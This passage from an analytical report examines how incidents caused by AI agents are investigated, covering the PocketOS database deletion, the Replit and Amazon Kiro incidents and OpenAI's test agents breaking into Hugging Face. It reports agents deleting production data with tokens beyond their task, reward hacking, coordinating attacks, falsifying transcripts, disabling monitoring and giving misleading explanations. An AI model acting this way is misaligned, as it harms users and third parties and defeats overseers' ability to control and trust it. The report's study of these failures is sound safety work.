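| Radiology department | How much time did radiologists have for each image? Did anyone measure how often the software missed tumours? | Rotas, audits |
| Manufacturer | Had other hospitals reported similar misses, and did it warn this one? | Complaint files, safety notices |
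| Regulator | Did it require evidence from radiologists using the software, or only from tests of the software alone? | Authorisation documents |

If the log showed that the radiologist had reported the image as normal before opening the software's result, over-reliance on the software could not explain the missed tumour. If they had opened the result first, the investigator would still need to know whether they would have seen the tumour without it. Colleagues who did not know the outcome could read the image among many others, some with the software and some without. If most of them missed the tumour both with and without the software, neither the radiologist's attention nor the software's influence would be a sufficient explanation.

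The department might respond by adding a second radiologist. Wong and Pawlicki warn that a duplicate check can fail for the same reason as the first, such as when everyone in a busy clinic is short of time. Two radiologists could also make the same mistake if both see, before they start, that the software has left the image unmarked. The second check would be more independent if the software withheld its result until each radiologist had recorded a judgement.

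## Blameless postmortems and data losses caused by coding agents

Software companies usually have better records of an accident than hospitals do, because their systems log most commands. Many also investigate their own failures using a routine called the blameless postmortem. Engineers developed it for mistakes made by other engineers, but now also need it for those made by coding agents, AI agents that write software and run commands.

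### From Etsy to Google

John Allspaw, an engineering manager at the online marketplace Etsy, described blameless postmortems in a 2012 blog post that he later republished on his site, Kitchen Soap (2013). In a blameless postmortem, an engineer whose action contributed to an accident gives a detailed account without fear of punishment. *Reckoning With the Harm We Do* (DeVita, 2023) reproduces Allspaw's list of what the account should contain: what the engineer did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected, what they assumed, and how they understood the order of events.

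He argues that the person who typed the command often knows things that no log contains, such as which warning everyone had learned to ignore. Someone who expects a reprimand has a reason to leave such things out. Managers then know less about how people actually work, and the hazard remains for the next engineer. InfoQ's *Blameless Post-Mortems* (2014) goes further and claims that engineers who withhold facts guarantee a repeat of the failure. That is too strong, since a team can sometimes find a fault from logs alone.

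According to *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, Etsy's engineers also volunteered their mistakes, writing to colleagues to explain how they had made an error so that others would not repeat it. This fits Allspaw's argument, although the account is Etsy's own description of its culture.

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, made blameless postmortems a company routine. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of their book *Site Reliability Engineering*, advises teams to decide before any incident what will require a postmortem. Common criteria are data loss of any kind, downtime beyond a set limit, and a failure that monitoring missed. Senior engineers review each draft postmortem.

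Medrano Llama (2022) reproduces part of Google's teaching example, an invented failure of a Shakespeare search service. It helps to illustrate the usual parts of the document:

- **Trigger:** the event that set off the failure, here a surge of searches after the discovery of a new sonnet.
- **Impact:** 66 minutes of downtime and an estimated 1.21 billion lost queries, with no effect on revenue.
- **Timeline:** what happened, and what the responders knew at each point.
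- **Contributing factors:** very high load, combined with a fault that used up resources whenever a search failed.
- **What went well:** anything that limited the harm and is worth keeping.
- **Repairs:** changes to the system, each with an owner and a date so that someone can check on it.

A Google engineer released an update that took down a critical service, but he reversed it so quickly that the failure lasted four minutes. He described the incident at a company meeting in 2014. The founders applauded him, and colleagues gave him two bonuses.

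The blameless format does not tell the author how to find causes. Google's teams choose their own techniques, and reviewers judge whether the root cause is "sufficiently deep". A blameless review can therefore stop at the overseer as easily as any other review. CAST is stricter because it requires investigators to ask what each controller believed. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* describes teams that record "human error" as the root cause and promise to take more care, and others that refuse to discuss a colleague's mistake. A more useful example in the article is a maintenance tool that removes every server from service if the user forgets to name one. A useful postmortem would lead the team to change that default, but to find it they have to discuss what the user typed.

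Blamelessness also has limits. In European aviation, SKYbrary's *Just Culture Manifesto* protects people whose decisions match their training and experience, but not those responsible for gross negligence or wilful violations.

There is limited evidence that postmortems work, despite their popularity. Google says "with confidence" that its investment in them has led to fewer outages, but it gives no figures. A later Google chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, credits a blameless culture with more reliable systems, based on the company's experience. Google was also improving its software and monitoring, so its experience alone is not enough to isolate the effect of the reviews. A fair test would compare how many repairs teams with different review practices complete and how often similar failures recur.

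### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. The database held the live data these companies relied on, and the cloud provider Railway hosted it. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, gave the first account. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. This required an access token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete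 data. The agent sent a single command through Railway's API, the interface that lets programs control the service, and Railway's system did not require confirmation. Within nine seconds, the volume and its attached backups were gone.

Crane published this about 30 hours later, when he still thought he had lost three months of data. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. He spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

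Abdelwahab gave Railway's account a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the command, the token and the immediate deletion, and reports that Railway had since recovered all the data. Crane had quoted Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes its backups. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable on screen.

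The two men also disagree about tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones that work only in one workspace, project or environment, and says PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Most of the limits he lists restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains would probably have needed access to the production environment, so it might still have been able to delete the volume. The exception is a type of authorisation with detailed permissions, which Railway designed for outside apps.

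Another customer had already lost data through the same command. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's help forum, antjanlaban (2026) describes trying to remove one of two conflicting volumes on 13 April and deleting the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Customers who used Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to reverse a deletion. Railway changed the command only after the PocketOS deletion.

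The forum post mentions no AI, so it is good evidence that the command was dangerous whether a person or an agent sent it. The agent may still have made a difference, because the customer in the post meant to delete a volume and chose the wrong one, while nobody had asked the Cursor agent to delete anything.

The employee told one customer that the loss was permanent, yet Railway recovered PocketOS's data after the same kind of deletion. The disaster backups may not have covered that customer's volume, or the employee may not have known about them. If support staff did not know what Railway could recover, that might also explain why Crane waited more than 30 hours without an answer.

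A postmortem could start from these entries:

| Part | Draft entry | Still to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Agent deletes a production volume while fixing a credential problem in staging | The full session log; whether anyone was watching |
| Impact | Three months of bookings and customer records unavailable for more than 30 hours; Railway later recovers the data | Number of businesses affected; time of full recovery |
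| Timeline | 13 April: another customer reports a loss through the same command. 24 April: the deletion; Crane alerts Railway within ten minutes. Following week: Railway reports the recovery and its repairs | When PocketOS created the token; when Railway located the surviving copy |
| Contributing factors | Over-broad token within the agent's reach; no confirmation or delay for API deletions; backups attached to the live volume; no enforced approval for destructive commands | Why each arrangement seemed reasonable to the people who chose it |
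| What went well | Fast alert; surviving copy of the data | Why Railway could not confirm sooner that a copy existed |

Railway says it has completed the first two repairs below and has promised to look at the third. The others are proposals that follow from the contributing factors, and their owners would have to agree to them and set dates.

| Repair | Owner | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hold volume deletions for 48 hours, including those made through the API | Railway | Done within a week |
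| Delay the deletion of backups as well | Railway | Done within a week |
| Make each token's powers obvious when a customer creates it | Railway | None given |
| Keep a copy of the data with another provider and practise restoring it | PocketOS | To set |
| Store powerful tokens where agents cannot read them | PocketOS | To set |
| Block destructive commands until a person approves them | Cursor | To set |

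The 48-hour delay is the strongest of these, because it works no matter who sends the command and gives people time to notice. A confirmation message would be weaker, since an agent can confirm a command as easily as it can send one. Crane therefore asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete on its own, such as approval by text message.

The delay does not cover every deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later Railway customer, docrocket-mad, described destroying data with a command inside the database, which left the volume intact. The forum reply was that the safeguards used for PocketOS did not apply. The customer complained that Railway's post about PocketOS had made its protection sound broader than it was. Railway's customer guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, now includes a way to restore a database to a chosen moment.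 It also advises customers to practise restoring backups, because "a backup you have never restored is unverified".

### The careless user and the rogue agent

When a coding agent causes a data loss, investigators now have two easy explanations at which they can stop looking for causes. The familiar one is that the user should have checked. In sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, another thread on Railway's forum, one reply assures customers that they will be fine if they don't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". The newer one is that the AI went rogue, as in Computing's headline *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

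Each explanation is partly true. PocketOS did leave a powerful token where an agent could find it, and by Crane's account the agent broke a written rule against destructive commands. But an investigator who looks no further than the user will recommend more care, and one who looks no further than the agent will probably recommend adding a line to its instructions. Both remedies are only reminders, a point Crane makes about the instructions vendors give their agents, which he calls "advisory, not enforcing".

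Allspaw argues against blame because people who fear punishment withhold details about what they did. This concern still applies to the people who gave the agent its token and permissions, since they know why they did so, but not to the agent, which has no job to lose and whose commands can be logged regardless of any threat. Blaming the agent may seem like a kind way to protect those people, but it can leave their knowledge out of the review.

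After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed the principles it had violated and said it had guessed instead of verifying. Crane's headline calls this a "confession", and he presents it as the agent "on the record, in writing". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution because some details come from the chatbot's own report.

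That caution is right because a language model generates such a confession from the text it is given, which here presumably included the session, the rules and a question about why it had done something destructive. It can write a plausible confession whether or not that confession describes the process that led to the command. Investigators can check the rules file to see whether the rule existed, and the log should show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, but they cannot check "I guessed" in this way. The confession, as Crane quotes it, also omits the token from the unrelated file, without which the agent's guess might have done no harm.

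An engineer's account can be wrong too, but it draws on memories of what the engineer saw and expected at the time. Unlike with a person, investigators can rerun an agent many times from the same starting point, with and without the token, and count how often it tries to delete the volume.

An earlier case shows how misleading an agent's explanations can be. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to Fortune (2025), it then told him that he could not restore the data by rolling back the system, but he recovered the data himself. SaaStr later noted that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which is a more useful explanation for the wrong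 answer than dishonesty. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent also said it had "panicked instead of thinking", a description that does not identify a fault an engineer could repair.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a better account in a post that NDTV reproduces. He wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible". Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, so that an agent working on one could not reach the other. It also worked on a mode that let users plan with the agent without risking their code. The freeze had been only an instruction, whereas these changes put limits in the software. Masad promised a postmortem in the same post, so Replit chose its main repairs before it had finished investigating.

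### Amazon and "user error"

Lemkin wrote that Replit's agent had gone rogue. Amazon blamed the user in a similar case involving Kiro, a coding agent made by its cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that in mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a live system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted the service for 13 hours. Employees said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed the usual approval from a second person.

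In a public correction, Amazon confirmed a brief interruption to one service, Cost Explorer, in one region, but did not say how long it lasted. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and did not address the report that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. Amazon has therefore confirmed the outage, the misconfigured permissions and the use of an AI tool, while the reported 13-hour duration and the deletion come from unnamed sources. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon said the claim that this event had affected AWS was "entirely false".

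Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* observes that this is hard to reconcile with Amazon's description of the incident as simple user error. If one engineer's permissions allow a tool to take down a live service, the company has a weakness in how it grants access. Peer review addresses that weakness, although a second reviewer can also miss things.

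Amazon argues that the same failure could have happened with any tool or by hand. People do make similar mistakes without an agent, as the Railway customer did by deleting the wrong volume. But it's still unclear whether an engineer working by hand would have chosen to delete and rebuild a live environment. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To support that, it would need to compare error rates for similar tasks with and without them.

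A fuller review would also examine what encouraged the engineers to let Kiro work without intervention. Employees said that Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked their use closely. Nobody has shown that this target influenced these engineers. An investigator could ask them, but they would need to feel safe answering.

Amazon's public language could make engineers less willing to speak openly about mistakes. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) praises AWS for normally taking responsibility for its outages, and says he cannot recall it demanding a correction to coverage of an ordinary one. In this case, he accuses Amazon of protecting the coding tool's reputation at its engineers' expense. AWS may run its internal review process, called Correction of Error, without blame, but an engineer who has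 seen a colleague's mistake become the official explanation still has a reason to say less after the next incident.

### What the reviews leave out

Public versions of a postmortem can differ from internal ones. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week. Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, quotes a briefing note for a meeting about recent outages. The contributing factors listed in the note included "novel GenAI usage" for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document and reported that someone had removed a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

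Amazon later wrote that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the error spread further than they should have. The company again called this user error, and says it has fixed the issue and updated its guidance. Without the evidence behind both drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether the reference was deleted because it was wrong or because it was accurate and embarrassed the company.

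Reviews also tend to end at the boundary of the company that writes them. Railway examined its own API and tokens, but not how Cursor handles approvals. All five changes that Crane lists as necessary are for PocketOS's suppliers to make. He does not say whether his Cursor settings required a person to approve commands, or what the person running the session was doing. A manager can promise colleagues that they will not lose their jobs for being candid, but nobody could offer PocketOS and its suppliers similar protection from each other, and Crane had already contacted lawyers.

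Teams may also fail to finish the repairs they list. Google's suggested review questions cover whether each repair has the right priority, but not whether the team completed the repairs from earlier incidents. Railway's promise to reconsider how customers choose tokens has no date or named owner. It might be dropped without action, like the 13 April forum thread, which an automated message marked as solved after nobody replied.

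The largest omission in the PocketOS accounts concerns the model. Crane left Anthropic's responsibility for a later article. Abdelwahab wrote that a "next word predictor" will do what such a machine does, which treats the agent's behaviour as if nobody could have changed it. But Anthropic trained the model, tested it and decided it was ready for release. Investigators would need to know whether those tests included a case in which an agent finds a token it was never given, and what the model did with the token. PocketOS and Railway can raise that question in a postmortem, but they need Anthropic's records to answer it.

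## Investigating autonomous agents inside an AI company

A company that investigates its own agents has the records that PocketOS and Railway lacked, because it trained the model, set the task and kept the logs. But its investigators work for the managers whose decisions they may need to question.

### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) provides a framework that sorts the causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

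System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the data, feedback and methods used to train it, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools). Contextual factors are specific to one use: the task, the tools and the available information. Examples are a vague request, an account with more access than the task needs, and a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent does. It may overlook something, misjudge what it means, choose a bad plan or make mistakes in carrying out a good one. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to describe behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

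Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors, so an analyst who has found the agent's mistake still has to look for what produced it. In the PocketOS case, the agent's unchecked guess would be a cognitive error, and the powerful token it could access would be a contextual factor. Anything in Anthropic's training that encouraged such guesses would be a system factor. Some causes fit two groups. For example, a badly chosen reward is part of the system but also defines the agent's goal. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting it in whichever group best points to a remedy.

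They also list the records that an investigator needs.

| Records | Contents | What they help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside information, reasoning traces, actions, times | All three kinds of cause; traces and actions are the main evidence of cognitive errors |
| System documentation and access | Training data and methods, change logs, exact version, a way to rerun the agent | Mainly system factors; reruns can test all three |
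| Tool information | What each tool could do, permissions, errors, state before and after use | Contextual factors |

The list links users' prompts only to contextual factors. This seems too narrow, because an investigator must read a request to show that an agent misunderstood it.

Reasoning traces are the text a model produces while it works through a task. They have one advantage over the "confession" Crane obtained from his agent, which is that the model writes them before it acts. But Ezell and colleagues warn that a trace does not always match the process behind the action. Developers who penalise a model for reasoning about cheating can also teach it to keep signs of cheating out of its trace. Investigators can check a trace against the logged actions.

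Without such records, an investigator may be unable to choose between very different explanations. In 2025, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public accounts whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the instructions from its user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Engineers would need to separate trusted from untrusted text more clearly in the first case, and change how the model responds to malicious commands in the second.

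Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs by default and keep them longer when agents do risky work. They cite Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Investigators at OpenAI later had to reconstruct events from about two months before the harm. Under a 30-day limit, the records of those events would have been deleted.

### Where the framework stops

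The framework's description of an agent maps onto the control loop in CAST. Observation corresponds to feedback, understanding to the process model, decision-making to the control algorithm, and execution to the control action. An investigator using the framework asks roughly the same questions as one using CAST would ask about a single controller, but examines in more detail how that controller came to be the way it is. In CAST, the investigator then asks the same questions about supervisors, managers and regulators. Most of the framework's factors would lie on the lowest levels of an AcciMap.

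Ezell and colleagues drew on methods that cover organisational causes. They describe the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), an aviation scheme whose four levels are unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Their own list of factors has no entry for supervision, staffing, deadlines or incentives. They call the list incomplete, so an investigator could add these, but the records they ask for also leave them out. A change log can show that a developer altered a reward, but they don't ask for the minutes, staff messages or release schedules that might show why.

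One of their examples is an April 2025 update from OpenAI that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. The framework handles that explanation well, as a system factor, but it does not lead the investigator to ask who approved the release, what tests they had seen or how much time they had.

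The framework also has no category for an overseer who sees an agent misbehave and lets it continue, an omission that matters in the largest case so far.

### OpenAI's causes and remedies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, attributes the agents' behaviour to their task design and training, and their escape to security weaknesses.

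Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation had never been solved by any model, despite many attempts. These made up 22 percent of all the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Agents were more likely to join the discussion when they were allowed to reason more. OpenAI's accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), has a section headed "Difficult tasks without a safe exit".

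Training had made cheating more likely. OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded agents for copying a hidden answer or tampering with the computer systems around them. Earning a reward in a way the task's designer did not intend is called reward hacking, and it became more common during the training of the model mainly responsible for the intrusion.

OpenAI concluded that its security controls were too weak for what the agents could do. It had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, because it wanted the evaluation to measure the models' full ability.

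OpenAI tested one of these links in preliminary experiments, giving agents the instructions and scaffolding from its products. In some tests, the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100. Most arrows on an AcciMap have weaker evidence behind them. The result also complicates the ranking of remedies, which puts instructions last, because instructions were part of what changed. But the experiments did not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the scaffolding, and a large evaluation could still produce some intrusions at one-hundredth of the rate.

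The company's plan has four parts:

1. Isolate research systems more strongly, with several independent layers of protection.
2. Monitor agents' reasoning and actions more widely, with alerts to staff at any hour.
3. Change training and testing to discourage cheating, and set thresholds for intervening in a training run.
4. Centralise incident response, and define what staff must escalate and who may stop an evaluation.

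The isolation measures are the strongest, because they can work even when training has failed. Monitoring is less certain to work. OpenAI says its new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion, but it made that claim after studying this incident, and a fair test would use other incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which carries an Associated Press story, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

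The plan does not clearly address one of the causes. It includes training models to be more honest about potential failures, but no separate measure to remove impossible tasks or let an agent stop without penalty. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every problem has a proper solution. If so, letting agents give up safely would be more useful than trying to find every faulty task.

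### The alert on 27 June

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the intrusion, which took place between 11 and 13 July. The technical report records these signs but explains little about how staff interpreted them.

| Date | Who | What they had seen | What they did | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | An agent using the message board; cases of forbidden internet access | No action recorded | Whom the team told |
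| 27 June | On-call staff | Suspicious network activity, traced to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using a message board | Advised that the evaluation need not stop | Their reasons, and who made the decision |
| 5–6 July | Incident responders and leaders | Signs of an administrator-level compromise of an internal service | Took the service offline and made repairs | Why leaders did not know about the message board; who approved the restart on 7 July |
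| 17 July | Staff who contacted Hugging Face | Hugging Face's announcement of an intrusion | Asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data | Whether they knew of the earlier signs |

Like the Tempe operator, the on-call staff were overseers, but they were paying attention, the alert worked, and they found its source. The investigation needs to explain why they thought the evaluation could continue.

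The evidence allows several explanations. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so an alert traced to such a test may have seemed harmless. The staff may have trusted the isolated environment to contain the agents. They may also have lacked the authority or means to stop the run. OpenAI now plans to clarify who can make such decisions and is building tools to halt evaluations quickly, which suggests that both needed improvement. Each explanation would require a different fix, and only the staff involved can say which is right.

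According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise the existence of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication on 5 and 6 July. On-call staff had identified the board more than a week earlier. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the intrusion began four days later.

OpenAI partly explains the gap by saying that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. A security responder might see a compromised service to repair, while a researcher who studies agents' behaviour might see agents cooperating against the rules. The report does not establish that this happened here.

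News accounts treat these groups of people as one. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet, when in fact one team knew. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. These two failures need different remedies. Better feedback helps an organisation notice signs, but if it sees them and carries on, it needs a different rule for stopping.

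OpenAI has adopted such a rule for its most severe alerts. Staff now have 30 minutes to show that an alert is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule might not have changed the outcome on 27 June, because it belongs to the system that monitors agents' reasoning, and the June alert came from a cybersecurity tool. Staff might also have dismissed real activity as a false alarm because they expected it from a hacking test. The planned escalation triggers do cover security signals, so their exact wording will matter.

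OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It adds, fairly, that it is speaking with hindsight. To judge the on-call staff, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts they handled in those weeks and how many they were right to close.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. This is the report's main weakness as an accident investigation, since the purpose of a blameless review is to collect an account of what people knew and expected.

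Of the four questions, the report best answers the one about remedies. It assigns them to OpenAI, which has the power to carry them out, and most of them change the design of systems or training. The factors it identifies are mainly in the agents, their training and the security of the research environment. Incident response is the only part of management that it examines. It describes OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee as reviewers of the repairs, but does not say what either knew before July. It records the overseers' decision but barely explains it. The report discusses OpenAI's models at length and says very little about its people, whereas the NTSB's finding on Tempe named a person first.

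### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also let three outsiders examine the incident. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on the company's premises. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and did not pay them. It could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

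Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI writes instead that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

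The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, this suggests an error in decision-making, since the agents had understood the limits. The transcripts are not fully reliable evidence, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of those the investigators evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, so the 7 percent figure may refer to different records. Either way, an investigator needs at least one log that the agent cannot alter.

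The investigation could not determine the organisational causes. It formally covered 26 June to 13 July, including the June alert, but the investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July and on the agents' actions. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. Agents' transcripts can show when a message appeared on the board, but they are poor evidence of what on-call staff told their managers. The investigators would have needed staff messages, on-call records and interviews about the decision to continue to establish that. The lack of findings about management is therefore not evidence that management worked well.

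### Pressure to keep testing

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* carries a New York Times report based partly on internal messages. Months before the incident, two employees emailed executives to warn that OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no new security protocols followed. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company took such concerns seriously but recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

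This is the most specific evidence that an incentive had an effect, because it connects a warning to a reply and the reason for that reply. It does not show that the on-call staff in June felt the same pressure. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so pressure to launch it cannot explain the decision. Launch schedules for other models might still have affected how many tests ran at once and how willing people were to interrupt them.

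Workload may also have contributed. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters account that quotes four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures. They said that OpenAI often runs many evaluations at once, that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data, and that OpenAI did not monitor its evaluation system by default. The alerts in June and July show that some monitoring existed, so the last claim probably refers to closer monitoring of what the models were doing. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks on agents' reasoning had focused more on internal coding work than on research.

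David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's products, resigned in the autumn and blamed the company's culture. According to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI rushes from launch to launch and cannot give safety the care it needs. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection to keep inevitable human errors from becoming catastrophes.

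California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar claim when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations, and a CAST analysis would still need to link that culture to a particular decision.

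IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these cases were attacks on outsiders. If staff had already dealt with many of them without serious harm, another agent breaking its limits may have looked routine, much as uneventful laps made the Tempe car look safe. That could help to explain the June decision. But OpenAI may have discovered many of the cases only after July, so an investigator would need to know when staff learned of each one.

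In August, OpenAI said it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, but by mid-November it had apparently published no findings. It has reported progress on a different review, of its agents' actions. *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, a Reuters story in The Standard, describes a search through roughly 50 petabytes of data. That search may uncover further intrusions, but data about agents' activity is unlikely to show why the staff on call on 27 June thought the evaluation could continue.

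## Do the methods change what investigators find?

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion does not explain why its on-call staff let the evaluation continue. An investigator using CAST would have had to ask why, but the staff might not have answered, and their answer might not have made the next evaluation safer. Supporters of systemic methods claim that the methods lead investigators to list more organisational factors, that they change the recommendations, and that they reduce later accidents. Each claim needs its own evidence. Researchers have used the Tempe crash to compare the methods and to test whether analysts agree. The evidence on recommendations and later accidents comes almost entirely from other fields, mainly railways and hospitals.

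### One accident, several methods

Researchers usually test the claim about organisational factors by analysing one accident with several methods. Stanton applied eight methods to the Tempe crash, and three human-factors experts then rated the methods. Only AcciMap and CAST covered every system level. AcciMap also met six of seven principles of accident causation, more than any other method. Those six include the principles that several people and organisations contribute to an accident and that poor communication between levels plays a part. The one it did not meet is that work drifts from safe to unsafe over time.

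The ratings describe what the methods can cover, but they don't show that either method helped anyone find more in the Tempe crash. The experts judged coverage by what analysts typically include and what each method's guidance specifies, so they could have given the same ratings without reference to the crash. The seven principles came from Rasmussen, who also devised AcciMap, and Stanton and his co-authors concede that AcciMap's high score is perhaps no surprise. They also rated practicality themselves, after doing the analyses. But Stanton wasn't simply favouring his own work, since he had helped to develop one of the methods that scored lower than AcciMap.

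The experts also rated the evidence that each method is reliable (analysts who repeat an analysis get the same result) and valid (the result is correct). Fault tree analysis, a technique from the 1960s that traces an accident back through combinations of failures, scored high on both. AcciMap scored medium, and the experts entered "N/A" for CAST.

In *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (2012), Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter compared AcciMap, STAMP and HFACS, the four-level aviation scheme, on an accident during a led outdoor activity. Separate analysts used each method, so what one method revealed could not influence the results of the others, but any differences in the results could come from the analysts or the methods.

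Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, applied three methods themselves to the February 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg in north-west England, which killed one passenger. The train had run over a defective set of points that a local track manager, who had volunteered to do a routine inspection five days earlier, had forgotten to check. They compared AcciMap and STAMP with a model that Australia's transport investigators had adapted from James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. Critics call the Swiss cheese model outdated because they think it reduces accidents to a sequence of events. Underwood and Waterson found that all three methods took a systems approach and that the older model was still usable.

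One likely reason is the quality of their source. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), Britain's official investigator, had already connected the forgotten inspection to restricted track access and limited staff. It had also found that Network Rail, which runs the infrastructure, did not fully understand how to maintain the points. When the original investigators have already identified organisational causes like these, the method used to reanalyse the accident probably matters less.

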